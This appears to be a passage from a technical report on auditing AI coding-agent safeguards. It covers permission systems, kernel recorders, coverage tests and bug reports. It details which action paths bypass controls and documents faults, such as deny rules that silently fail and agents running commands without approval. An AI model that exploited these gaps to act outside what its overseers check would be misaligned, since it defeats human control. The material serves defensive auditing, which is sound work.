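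Finally, a stop command has to end the work. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept going in all five runs. Codex CLI did end the process, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. If a stop command counts as a declared limit, Claude Code's result is a silent failure, because the user sees a confirmation while the task continues. *Ring-0 by Default* detected this by checking the container's process list instead of relying on the tool's reply.

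## Checking permission systems against operating-system records

A permission system logs only the actions it checks, so every decision in its log can be correct even if many actions went unchecked. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' agents, states that its guarantees, including its rule of denying actions by default, hold only for operations that pass through one of its enforcement points.

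Even when an action reaches the permission system, the log may not record the result. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the audit log in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

A single entry in an agent's own record can leave out a lot of activity. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) gave Codex a bibliography with some invented citations and asked it to find the invented ones. The model wrote a short script to look up seven titles in Crossref, a public database of publications. Codex's own record lists this as one action, while the operating system's record shows 35 connections to Crossref. The agent later ran a script for searching Google Scholar, which failed because a component was missing. This time the operating system's record confirmed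 that little had happened, since the script had read its own file and contacted no host.

### What the kernel records

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Scripts that an agent runs also make system calls, so a recorder in the kernel can capture their actions even if the scaffold does not. An auditor can use the recorder's output as ground truth because the recorder is separate from the permission system.

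Many recorders for Linux use eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a system that tracks agents' files and processes, explains how eBPF works. An eBPF program attaches to a kernel hook, a point that events of a certain kind pass through, and runs whenever one does. (These hooks are unrelated to the ones in Claude Code.) Before loading the program, the kernel checks, among other things, that it will access memory safely. The program then passes its event records to ordinary software through a buffer.

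A busy machine produces many events unrelated to the agent. The monitoring tool in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) filters them out by following every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from their own recorders in 12 comparisons, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

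Kernel records can reveal behavior that tests of the final result miss. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three of the agent's runs passed the task's tests. Two reviewers who inspected summaries of the kernel records found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of these combinations, including eight with unrequested network access.

These records have three main weaknesses as evidence. They are reliable only if the kernel is, and *Agent-Warden* assumes that it is. They also cover only one machine. If an agent asks a remote server to delete a note, the local kernel can record the connection but not the deletion, so an auditor still has to check the note store. Finally, as Toyoda and colleagues point out, the events don't include the request's content or the tool's name, so the auditor has to work out which event belongs to which action.

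### Fifteen paths and eight placements

To measure which actions a control checks, Toyoda and colleagues first listed 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. These include tool calls to remote servers, tool calls to local servers, programs that the scaffold starts, direct network connections and work that the agent delegates to another agent. They used two AI models to propose and review candidates, and the list may not be complete.

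They then identified eight places where developers put controls. Several involve a gateway, a separate program that receives tool calls from the scaffold and forwards them to the tool servers. For each placement, they worked out which of the 15 paths a control there could check:

| Placement | Paths checked, on paper | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The content of the request |
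| Same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, plus 1 prevented | The content of the request |
| Same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, plus 1 prevented | The content of the request |
| Scaffold's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Scaffold's own permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the scaffold | 5 | Argument values |
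| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and process history |

Whether some of the other paths are checked depends on how the operator sets up the system. For example, a scaffold's permission system checks a helper agent's actions if the helper shares that system. Five of the 15 paths pass through no control outside the kernel. One of these five is a background process, such as a test server that keeps running after the command that started it has returned. The permission system can check the command but not what the server does later.

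These counts give every path equal weight. A gateway that covers one path could still check most of an agent's actions if the agent works mainly through remote tools.

At least one prediction also looks too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues assume that a scaffold's permission system does not check operations the scaffold's process carries out directly, and they cite Claude Code's file tools as an example. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's permission rules cover those tools. The prediction may hold for other scaffolds, but an auditor should not apply it to Claude Code without testing it.

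For a specific product, guardscope first makes a static prediction from the source code. For each path, it works through a checklist of what the control would have to intercept, what code would be evidence that it does, and whether the path is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain. It cites the files that support each verdict. Toyoda and colleagues also classified dozens of existing products by placement, mostly from documentation, and found that gateways were the largest group.

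### Replaying 15 actions

The second stage tests the prediction on a running system. It has 15 actions, which are not the same as the 15 paths. Seven are tool calls to remote or local servers. The other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials without going through a tool call. Each run has four steps:

1. The framework installs fixed versions of the scaffold and the control. It also starts Tracee, an eBPF sensor that the software under test cannot select or modify.
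2. It performs the readiness test: the control must refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal.
3. If the control passes, the framework replays the 15 actions through the scaffold. No model is involved, so the actions are the same every time.
4. It compares the control's log with the kernel record and classifies each action.

To match the two records, the framework attaches an identifier to each tool call, and the control has to repeat it in its log. An action that bypasses the control leaves no log entry, so the framework recognizes it in the kernel record by its target, which the researchers fix in advance. The comparison works as follows:

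| Control's log | Kernel record | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Action allowed | Action took effect | Checked and allowed |
| Action denied | No trace of the action | Checked and denied |
| Action denied | Action took effect | Reported as a denial that did not hold |
| No decision | Action took effect | Bypassed |
| No decision | A block outside the policy stopped the action | Prevented |

If the evidence is inconclusive, the action counts as indeterminate. The framework can run without the sensor, but it then labels all its results as self-reported and unverified.

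Without the readiness test, calls that pass through a gateway would count as bypassed if the gateway were still starting up or the framework were not yet receiving its log. The researchers would then report a gap in coverage that does not exist once the system is ready.

Omitting the test could also make a control look better than it is. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded. A developer who forgets to load them can see "governed" on the dashboard while the toolkit enforces no rules. A coverage measurement alone might classify the actions as checked and allowed, because they passed through the toolkit. In the readiness test, the forbidden action would succeed, and the run would be stopped.

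This is also a clear silent failure, because the dashboard shows a safeguard that has no rules to enforce. Microsoft recommends using a strict mode in production that denies everything no rule explicitly allows, and says it is working on a startup warning. The toolkit already fails closed if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy.

Passing the readiness test shows only that each enforcement point can refuse one action at the start of the run. Its rules could still be incomplete, or it could stop working before the run ends.

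### What the controls checked

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with Pi, an open agent scaffold. For the gateway they used part of Microsoft's toolkit. For the kernel they used ActPlane, a policy engine that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built with eBPF. Three of the placements show the pattern:

| Control | Tool calls (7) | Other actions (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network connections blocked | 7 checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
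| Pi's own permissions plus a gateway | 7 checked | 8 bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

When Pi's permissions and the gateway were used together, they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect in every run without any policy evaluation. Someone who read only the two controls' logs would have seen seven properly checked calls and no sign of the other eight actions.

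The researchers chose the actions and replayed them without a model, so the figure of 8 in 15 does not estimate how often real agents bypass their controls. A scaffold's permission system is supposed to check commands that arrive as tool calls, but in this test the scaffold started the processes directly, so there was no tool call to check. The figure therefore does not mean that Pi's permissions ignore every shell command.

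Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This fits the combination they tested, since Pi's permissions already checked every tool call before the gateway was added. But their results suggest that other combinations could add coverage. Blocking direct network connections stopped two of the eight actions that Pi's permissions missed, and the kernel record confirmed that neither took effect.

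The kernel result is more surprising because ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. The actions use only four of the 15 paths, and a kernel control is predicted to cover all four, so it should have checked every action. ActPlane missed all the tool calls, and it missed one network action because of a documented gap in its hooks. Toyoda and colleagues treat the prediction as an upper limit and count the run as consistent with it. That reading is generous, because a buyer who relied on the prediction would have expected about twice the coverage.

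Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a hook it has been configured to use. The eight missed actions may not violate that guarantee, but they show why an auditor needs to test the installed product as well as consider where it sits in the system.

The two kinds of control also complement each other. Pi's permissions and the gateway checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that those two missed. Together they would check 14 of the 15 actions if each behaved as it did alone, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test the combination.

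The results were stable where the researchers repeated them. OpenClaw, a second scaffold, gave the same counts as Pi with a gateway for remote tools, and several placements gave the same counts on two types of processor. Still, the runs cover only two scaffolds, two gateways, one kernel control and the mechanisms built into Pi. The workload does not use 11 of the paths, so their coverage figures come only from the analysis on paper.

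Whether an action that bypasses a permission system counts as a failed safeguard depends on what someone declared the system would cover. Microsoft describes its toolkit as middleware in the application and says it does not isolate the operating system, so the eight actions do not contradict that description. But an operator who installed it and announced that every agent action was subject to policy would be wrong. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' actions, recommends excluding uncovered routes from any claim about enforcement coverage and clearly labeling components that only observe. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* proposes finding uncovered routes by listing every path by which an agent could change something outside its boundary.

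### Breadth and meaning

A kernel control can cover more paths than a permission system, but it has less information about each action. Suppose an agent deletes a note from a notes program on the same computer. The scaffold's permission system receives the name of the delete tool, the title of the note and the requesting session. A kernel control receives an event showing that a process changed a file. The event does not identify the tool or session that caused the change. If the program stores all its notes in one database file, the event may not distinguish deleting a note from adding one.

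*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, does not allow vendors to claim that they meet it on the basis of kernel monitoring alone. A control that works only in the kernel can enforce fixed prohibitions on files, network addresses and system calls, but it cannot judge whether an action matches the user's request.

Many rules that developers write for agents cannot be enforced with only the information the kernel provides. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. About 45% could be enforced through events such as starting a program or opening a file. Another 38% depended on file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect, and 17% concerned reasoning, writing style, and the like.

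Zheng and colleagues replayed 114 violations of rules that a kernel control can enforce. ActPlane, a kernel control, detected 77% of them, while three controls that inspect only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from actions taken by scripts or other programs that the tool call had started.

The lack of context also affects what an agent does after a refusal. An operating system normally returns a generic error that does not explain the rule or how to comply with it. When ActPlane refused an action and explained why, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations. Without the explanations, that share fell to 31.4%. A language model judged these outcomes, and the researchers agreed with it in every case they reviewed.

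AgentSight tries to restore some of the missing context by linking kernel events to the model's messages. It uses three clues, which are the process's descent from the agent, an event time within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and a file name, address or command that appears in both the response and the event. These clues are useful but not conclusive, because a process that waits a minute before acting falls outside the time window, and two sessions working on the same files could be hard to tell apart. A tool-call identifier is stronger evidence when one exists, but actions that bypass the tool layer don't have one.

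### Coverage and correctness

In guardscope, "checked" means that an action passed through an enforcement point, not that the control made the right decision. A control that inspected all 15 actions and allowed every one would have perfect coverage, even if its rules should have blocked some of them. The runs contain few denials, including one by Pi's policy engine and one by ActPlane, so they provide little evidence about decision quality. In component tests of the command checkers in eight coding agents, *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) cataloged 17 root causes of wrong authorizations, 15 of them enforcement defects.

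An auditor therefore needs two measurements:

share of forbidden actions refused = share that reach the control × share of those that it refuses

If 90% of forbidden actions reach a control and it refuses 80% of those, it refuses 72% overall. If only half reach it, it can refuse at most 50% overall, even with perfect rules.

A refusal also has to come in time. ActPlane can either block an operation before it happens or end the responsible process afterwards. The guardscope run used a mode that, according to Zheng and colleagues, supports only the second method. Ending a process can prevent further damage, but it can't restore a file the process has already deleted. Such a deletion would appear in the kernel record but not in a log entry that reads "denied".

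## Incident reports and bug trackers

Incident reports can show which safeguards fail in ordinary use, whereas most runtime tests cover only actions that researchers chose. A user who files an issue often states the setting, the version and the damage, and a maintainer may confirm the cause. But hardly anyone files an issue when a safeguard works, so these reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

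### Khan's catalog of budget overruns

For the catalog in *Token Budgets*, Khan started with GitHub agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept the 21 that offered a budget or token setting or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "max_turns", and found 167 candidates from 2023 to April 2026. Khan kept 110, each of which reports a loss, describes a mechanism or includes a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

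The catalog sorts these 110 entries in two ways:

| By type of case | Entries | By label | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incident | 63 | Bug, not fixed | 55 |
| Gap acknowledged by a maintainer | 28 | Bug, fixed by the framework | 27 |
| Feature request | 14 | Feature request | 21 |
| Borderline | 5 | Maintainer's description of a limitation | 7 |

The catalog's kappa of 0.837 applies to its labels. The 63 confirmed incidents come from a separate grouping, which Khan calls editorial and which cannot be derived from the labels. The count is therefore less certain than a reader might infer from the high kappa.

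Among the labels, raters found feature requests harder to agree on (κ = 0.727), because an issue titled "Can we control X?" can be a request or a complaint about a bug. They agreed less on the causes of the overruns (κ = 0.44 overall), but identified two of the eight fairly reliably: costs that the user could not see (κ = 0.78) and images that inflated the prompt (κ = 0.65).

Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a catalog of overruns omits those that a limit prevented.

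### Limits that existed and did not bind

The eight causes do not separate limits that failed from limits that were missing. For example, the category for missing budget features also includes features that a later release silently broke. The descriptions of individual cases are more useful here.

Mastra, a framework for building agents in TypeScript, has a component called TokenLimiter. According to the issue, the limiter did not run on every pass of the agent's loop. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50,000 tokens, and a conversation starts at 40,000 and grows by 10,000 with each tool result. The first call is within the limit. If the limiter runs only on that call, the sixth call sends 90,000 tokens, and the developer pays for all of them.

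In another case, a user wanted to stop a framework from repeating timed-out requests, but the framework ignored its maximum-retries setting. Each retry can cost money. Khan puts six entries from three frameworks in a category for options that the software silently dropped. These entries are the catalog's closest match to silent failure, although not every dropped option is a limit.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework, dropped a setting that turns off a model's "thinking", the reasoning text that providers bill for but may not show. Khan estimates that this text is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, so a user who believes thinking is off can badly underestimate the bill.

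Other issues in the same project describe missing or wrong token counts. If a spending cap relies on these counts, the actual bill can exceed the cap while the scaffold's own records show spending within it. In Khan's simulation, no session exceeded the cap when the provider reported usage accurately, but 666 of 1,000 sessions did when it reported only half of the usage.

### Overspending without a spending limit

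In the largest loss in the catalog, a user of the open-source assistant danswer unintentionally spent about $2,150. A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days when a bug made the program summarize its own conversation in a loop. Anthropic fixed the bug within two days. Khan mentions no spending cap in either case, so these losses show what an agent without a cap can cost and are not evidence that a declared limit failed.

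Many frameworks offer a limit on steps but none on money, and developers then use the first in place of the second. The two are only loosely related because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with each model call. If every step adds k tokens, the total sent in n steps is:

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

With a limit of 20 steps, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step sends 420,000 tokens in total. One that reads long web pages and adds 10,000 per step sends 2.1 million. Raising the limit to 40 steps roughly quadruples both totals. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which lowers the bill but doesn't make it easier to predict from the number of steps.

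In Khan's experiments, frameworks with only a step or turn limit spent up to 1,395% of the intended budget. The step limits held, so an audit should record these cases as a missing spending limit, unless the documentation presents the step limit as a way to control cost.

### Permission rules in Claude Code

Claude Code's release notes and vulnerability records are a good source on permission rules, because each entry describes a fault that the vendor has acknowledged and fixed. The news digest Matins (2026) summarizes the release notes, as does the developer blog of the IT company Classmethod in posts such as *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) and *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026). The vulnerability databases NVD and OSV describe older cases in *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* and *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), respectively.

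| Fixed in | Before the fix | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.120 | Deny rules did not protect some files | OSV |
| 2.1.7 | Deny rules did not protect some files, a fault similar to the earlier one | NVD |
| 2.1.162 | Permission rules did not apply to web domains that Claude Code had approved in advance | Classmethod |
| 2.1.163 | Rules set by an organization sometimes did not apply | Classmethod |
| 2.1.172 | Certain rules with wildcards, for web domains and file names, had no effect | Matins |
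| A release in June 2026 | Claude Code ignored bans on a server's tools for helper agents | Matins |
| 2.1.214 | Permission to edit one folder also covered other folders with the same name | Classmethod |
| 2.1.260 | Claude Code discarded file rules with parentheses in the path, so read-only folders were writable | Classmethod |

Matins calls the wildcard rules "silently broken" and advises users to review any deny rules that relied on them. The notes rarely state how long a fault existed and cannot show how many users had written an affected rule. A broken deny rule does no harm if the agent never tried the forbidden action.

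Version 2.1.260 also fixed the opposite fault, in which a single malformed rule made every file edit fail. Anyone affected would have noticed that fault at the first edit, but someone whose rule Claude Code had discarded might have noticed only after Claude Code changed a file in a folder that was supposed to be read-only.

Anthropic's notes also list a fix for a bug that let a user's allow rule override an ask rule set by an organization. This contradicted the documented order, in which ask rules take precedence over allow rules.

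Several changes from November 2026 make failures easier to see or contain. Anthropic added an option to block an action when a developer's check crashes. Previously, the action went ahead. Claude Desktop now shows a notice if an organization's remotely managed settings have not loaded. Another notice appears when the automatic reviewer returns no answer about a helper agent's tool call, a failure that the main view did not show before.

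The same release notes describe a deliberate narrowing of one safeguard. Tool calls made by "mods", a kind of extension, no longer prompt the user even if an ask rule covers the tool, though deny rules still apply. This behavior is correct according to the manual, but a user who wrote the ask rule before the change and does not read release notes would probably call it a failure.

### Reports that the vendor has not confirmed

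Issues on a public tracker are weaker evidence than release notes. theorydelta's *Claude Code deny rules do not enforce across MCP tools* (2026) collects a dozen of them. In issue 27040, Claude Code 2.1.49 read and edited files that matched a deny rule, with no prompt or error. In issue 26923, a hook (a check that users attach to tool calls) reported that it had blocked a command, but the command completed anyway and its output appeared next to the hook's message. theorydelta reports that this fault persisted through version 2.1.114 and that a later release fixed it.

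The page's evidence does not fully support its broader conclusion that the remaining gaps are "unfixed by design". The page treats the issues as confirmed, but Anthropic closed several as duplicates and issue 27040 went stale without a resolution, neither of which confirms a report. Anthropic closed two others as "not planned", which shows that it did not plan a fix, but not whether the behavior differed from what it had promised. Some of the complaints are that rules for a built-in tool did not restrict an outside program with access to the same file.

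Users can test some declared safeguards themselves. In a note on Stanford's code server, the developer xuwang describes agents that run unattended in a mode without permission prompts, with a short list of deny rules as their only guardrail. To confirm that deny rules work in this mode, xuwang banned a harmless printing command and had an agent try it, and Claude Code blocked it. xuwang also warns that Claude Code silently ignores an invalid settings file in unattended runs, so a typing error can remove every deny rule. Running the same harmless test at the start of each session would catch this failure.

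### Reports about other coding agents

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a public forum where its staff answer bug reports. In the thread *Running terminal commands without permission*, a Windows user of version 2.4.21, built in January 2026, writes that the agent ran terminal commands without asking. Staff replied that a few users had seen commands run despite the confirmation settings after recent updates. They suggested reloading the window or returning to an earlier version while they investigated.

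Another user found Cursor's agent running commands that were not on the allowlist, the list of commands it may run without asking for approval. The usual workaround was already on and had not helped. A staff member called this "a critical issue" and wrote that Cursor should enforce the list regardless of other settings.

A third report, *`subagentStart` Hook Deny Is Not Enforced* by cy_c, concerns a hook that limits which models helper agents may use. The hook denied a request, but Cursor did not enforce the denial, even though the user had marked the hook as fail-closed. That setting is normally meant for hooks that crash, so it would not necessarily help when a hook works and Cursor does not enforce its decision. Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and filed a bug.

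Some bugs make an agent ask for approval too often. *Project-level .cursor/permissions.json not loaded; ~/.cursor/permissions.json works* reports that Cursor did not read the allowlists in a project's own settings file, although the documentation said it would. The staff confirmed "a real bug, not a misconfiguration" and said they would either fix the program or correct the documentation, which would remove the mismatch without changing the program's behavior. In *Allow list not respected at all*, shteren reports having to approve harmless search commands every time in Google's Antigravity, despite listing them as allowed. A staff member had seen the same behavior.

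In July 2026, fengjikui (2026) proposed a fix for the open-source agent OpenCode in *fix(glob): enforce permissions on matched files*. OpenCode's file search checked the permission rules against the user's search pattern but not against the files it found, so a deny rule for a particular file might never be applied.

### Configuration and the boundaries between components

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied bugs in MCP servers more systematically. They found 13,555 repositories that use the protocol's Python library, removed unpopular ones and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 279. These had 8,304 closed issues in English. The researchers classified 3,282 of the issues as bug reports, and 407 of those reports (12%) were about MCP itself.

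They sorted the 407 into five categories of fault and surveyed practitioners, who confirmed that all five occur in practice. Their advice to developers is mostly about configuration and the points where components meet. It includes checking connection settings, validating response formats and keeping log messages separate from protocol messages. A local server often sends its replies through the same channel that programs use for printing text, so a stray log line can garble a reply.

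The study covers faults in servers rather than permission rules in hosts, but many of the permission faults above arise in similar places. Cursor did not load a settings file, and Claude Code discarded rules while reading a settings file. Other rules were lost between a main agent and its helpers, or between an organization's settings and a user's. Testing only the function that compares a call with a rule would miss all of these faults, because that function never receives the right rule or the right call.

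### Who reports a failure, and who doesn't

Users are more likely to report a safeguard that prompts them too often than one that fails silently, because the prompts annoy them every day and they may never notice the failure. Suppose unnecessary prompts and a broken deny rule each affect 1,000 people. Half notice the prompts, but only 1% notice that the rule isn't working. If one in ten of those who notice files a report, the harmless fault produces 50 reports and the dangerous one produces one.

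Some reports turn out to be mistakes or misunderstandings. In *Compliance is a MAJOR ISSUE*, a Cursor user complains that the agent constantly ignores permissions. Staff explained that the selected run mode did not use the allowlist and recommended switching to one that does. Whether this counts as user error depends on how clearly the settings screen explains the difference. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, xfox reported that the agent had read a protected file without asking, but Google's staff could not reproduce the problem. In *How to set cursor CLI permissions on Linux?*, a user who wrote that Cursor's command-line permissions had no effect was asked to run a specific test because the configuration looked correct.

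Collections of issues add their own biases. Khan's catalog leaves out closed platforms, including Cursor and Replit. Taraghi and colleagues examined only closed issues, so faults that maintainers never resolved would not appear. They also used a language model to separate bug reports from other issues, and the best of the nine models they compared classified only 77% of 40 test cases correctly.

To reduce the bias from searching for failures, Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects, selected without requiring any sign of budget trouble. Twelve of them (60%, 95% Wilson interval: 39% to 78%) had at least one issue that seemed to qualify for the catalog, so the problem evidently also occurs in projects that weren't picked for having it. But one person classified all the issues, often from only the title and first comment, and the 60% is a share of projects, not of agent runs or users.

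### Why issue counts cannot rank products

The number of reports about a safeguard depends on much more than its reliability:

reports ≈ times the safeguard was needed × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose product A's safeguard is needed a million times and fails in 0.1% of cases, while product B's is needed 10,000 times and fails in 5%. A has 1,000 failures and B has 500. If users notice and report the same share of failures in both products, A gets twice as many reports even though B's safeguard fails at 50 times the rate.

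The number of entries for each project also depends on how Khan counts similar issues. The LangChain family of projects has 33 entries in Khan's catalog, Mastra has 17, CrewAI and AutoGen have 11 each, and Claude Code has 2. But one of the Claude Code entries refers to at least ten more issues with the same symptoms. If Khan had counted those separately, Claude Code would have at least 12 entries, more than CrewAI or AutoGen, for the same faults.

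Vendors also differ in how much they disclose. The table of Claude Code fixes is long partly because Anthropic publishes detailed release notes. A competitor that described the same repairs only as "bug fixes" would seem to have made none. Classmethod notes that Anthropic's own release notes for version 2.1.165 said only "bug fixes".

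## Static analysis and runtime testing compared

Bug reports cannot give a failure rate, so an auditor has to examine the software directly, by reading its code or by running it. How much each method can establish depends on the type of failure:

| Failure | What static analysis can establish | What runtime testing can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard absent | That no code between the model's request and the tool can stop the action, provided the search covers helper functions and outside libraries | That nothing stopped a particular attempt. A broken safeguard would give the same result |
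| Off by default | The default value, because it is usually written in the code | What a fresh installation does, including any settings that the installer or a remote server adds |
| On the wrong path | Which routes to an action skip the check, among the routes that the analyzer models | That a route is open, if the action gets through. Untried routes remain unknown |
| Skipped on one platform or mode | That the code contains a branch that skips the check, even if the auditor does not own that platform | What happens on the tested platform, including faults outside the code, such as a component that fails to load |
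| Defeated by concurrent calls | That the code checks a total and updates it later without a lock | That the limit fails and by how much, if the calls overlap and the limit is tight. A pass may be luck |
| Dependent on a flag the model sets | That the model can satisfy the check by itself | How often particular models set the flag without asking anyone |
| Hidden in closed-source code | Only what the documentation and any readable files declare | Whether the product stops the tested actions, but not why |

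Reading code works best for finding safeguards that are absent or off by default, because the answer is usually in one place in the code. It is weaker evidence of what will happen in use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scan that finds no approval step on a query for customer records. This result does not show that any records will leak.

The coding agent Crush has a safeguard that depends on the mode. Yao and colleagues learned from its source code that Crush prompts before ordinary MCP calls but approves them automatically when no user is present. Their live test used Crush interactively and got a prompt. Someone who had run only that test could have concluded that Crush always prompts.

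For concurrent calls, the faulty pattern is visible in the code. A scanner could search for code like the unlocked budget counter that Khan tested, but it would raise a false alarm if a lock elsewhere protected the counter. A runtime test with a tight budget could show whether concurrent calls actually exceed it.

Closed-source products are difficult to check with either method. Zhu and colleagues could not determine the state of 69 of 130 security mechanisms in closed-source scaffolds (53%), compared with 43 of 270 in open-source ones (16%). Runtime testing doesn't need source code in principle, but they ran tests only on products they classed as open-source, because many closed-source ones work through graphical interfaces that are hard to automate reliably.

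### Studies that used both methods

When Yao and colleagues ran seven MCP hosts, the behavior matched their reading of the source code except for one opencode feature that was not yet in the released version. Toyoda and colleagues' runs confirmed their predictions for the actions they tested, although the kernel control they deployed checked fewer actions than it could have from its position in the system. These results are encouraging, but both studies tested only a few products and only simple actions.

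A much larger comparison found less agreement between the two methods. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model and a few fixed rules to examine 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, then ran all but three of them in a sandbox. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but only about one in 12 was seen running any in the sandbox.

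The two methods also reported risks in different skills:

| Method that reported a risk | Skills |
|---|---|
| Both | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 1,653 |
| Runtime testing only | 708 |

Static analysis covers what a skill could do, whereas a single session shows a small part of what it does, so the counts of 1,653 and 708 should not be read as the number of times either method was wrong. Language models made the judgments for both methods, and the company that built the scanner ran the study without outside ground truth to check the labels against.

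The same study examined the list of tools that a skill's author can put in its header. In at least one major agent, this list lets the named tools run without a prompt and leaves all the others available, although a reader might take it for a restriction. Static analysis found that 457 of 770 such lists (59%) left out something the skill could do. In the sandbox, 91 of the skills with a list used a capability that such a list can express, and 54 of them (59%) used one that their own list omitted. The exact match is partly luck, because the 91 are not a random sample, but here both methods found that omissions are common.

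Zhu and colleagues' results show why an auditor who finds a safeguard in the code should also test it at runtime. All six products they ran can restrict which files an agent may touch. With the restriction on, attacks on files outside the permitted folders succeeded in none of the 40 checks on Codex CLI, none of the 40 on gptme, and at least 36 of 40 on each of the other four products, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The developers may never have claimed that some of these restrictions covered the routes the attacks took, so a successful attack does not necessarily mean that a product failed to do what was claimed. But a survey that recorded only whether the feature exists would have treated all six products alike.

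### How each method goes wrong

Static analysis reports too many failures when a limit is real but indirect, as in all six false alarms from Hou and colleagues' loop scanner. It also misses whatever its rules do not model. For example, the loop scanner reads only Python, so it cannot assess an agent written in TypeScript. Yao and colleagues' extractor missed 265 destructive tools. It did not recognize 131 of them as tools, often because the developer had registered them through a wrapper or generated them from a table, and better rules for judging tools would not help with these. It found the other 134 but detected no sign that they were destructive.

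Such gaps can also distort a result. The extractor flagged only 44 of the 178 tools in Yao and colleagues' sample that ask the user a question before a destructive action. The researchers found the rest by reading every repository that mentions elicitation. If they had relied on the extractor alone, they would have based their figures for fail-open behavior on about a quarter of the relevant tools.

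Runtime testing misses paths that nobody tries. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that writes permanent settings for the agent. The sandboxed agent never ran the script because none of the skills' other files mentions it, but someone reading the folder could find it immediately.

A runtime test can also make an idle safeguard look effective. When Zhu and colleagues tested read-only modes, attacks on gptme succeeded in none of 20 checks with the mode on, but also in none of 20 with it off. The result therefore provides no evidence that the mode did anything.

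A safeguard can block every attack in a test by preventing all work. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project folder as untrusted, successful attacks on Gemini CLI fell from 44 of 60 checks to none. The program refused to start in all 40 trials, so it also completed none of the legitimate work. Refusing to start protects the user, but the test did not measure how well Gemini CLI would restrict an untrusted project while working on it.

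A runtime record can lead an analyst to attribute an action to the wrong component. For a small group of skills, Pandey and colleagues also ran the sandboxed agent without the skill. Shell commands appeared in every control run, so their presence in runs with the skill did not show that the skill had caused them.

### Cost and scale

Static analysis takes far less time per project than runtime testing. Hou and colleagues ran the static steps on 264 projects and measured an average of 3.8 seconds per project. At that speed, analyzing all 6,549 projects in their study one after another would take about seven hours. Adding the language model that filters out false alarms raised the average to 31.2 seconds, but only projects with a suspicious loop need it.

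Zhu and colleagues' runtime tests covered six products with 23 tasks. The 2,500 trials used more than 2.2 billion tokens and took 589 hours of agent time, or about 98 hours per product. Testing 6,549 projects as thoroughly would take more than 640,000 hours, or about 73 years, although many trials could run at once. That estimate omits the work of building the test environments, writing the tasks and having at least two other researchers reproduce each task.

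The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the scanner looks for one type of fault while the runtime tests covered nine security mechanisms. Scripted tests without a model would also be cheaper. Pandey and colleagues scanned and ran more than 6,000 skills in about four weeks, so runtime testing can cover thousands of items if each gets a single short session. But all skills are installed by copying a folder, whereas scaffolds need different components, accounts and settings. Even among packaged MCP servers, Afsar could start only 195 of 400 without repairs.

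### Using code analysis to check sandboxes

The two methods can also work together inside a safeguard. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype that analyzes a tool's code in advance and restricts the tool with small sandboxes while it runs. In their example, a tool that writes text to a file also sends the size of the text to a metrics service, which the tool's description does not mention.

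The prototype handles this tool as follows:

1. The analyzer follows data through the code and looks for functions that write files or use the network. It summarizes these effects in a synopsis, which here lists a file write and a network transmission.
2. The application that runs the model compares the synopsis with a policy for the user's current request. The policy might allow writing in the project folder and forbid network traffic while the user works on confidential code.
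3. The analyzer cannot know which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore replaces the ordinary write function with a sandboxed version that checks the path against the policy before writing.
4. The analyzer examines the code again. It checks whether any file or network operation still lacks a sandbox, and whether the tool could alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.
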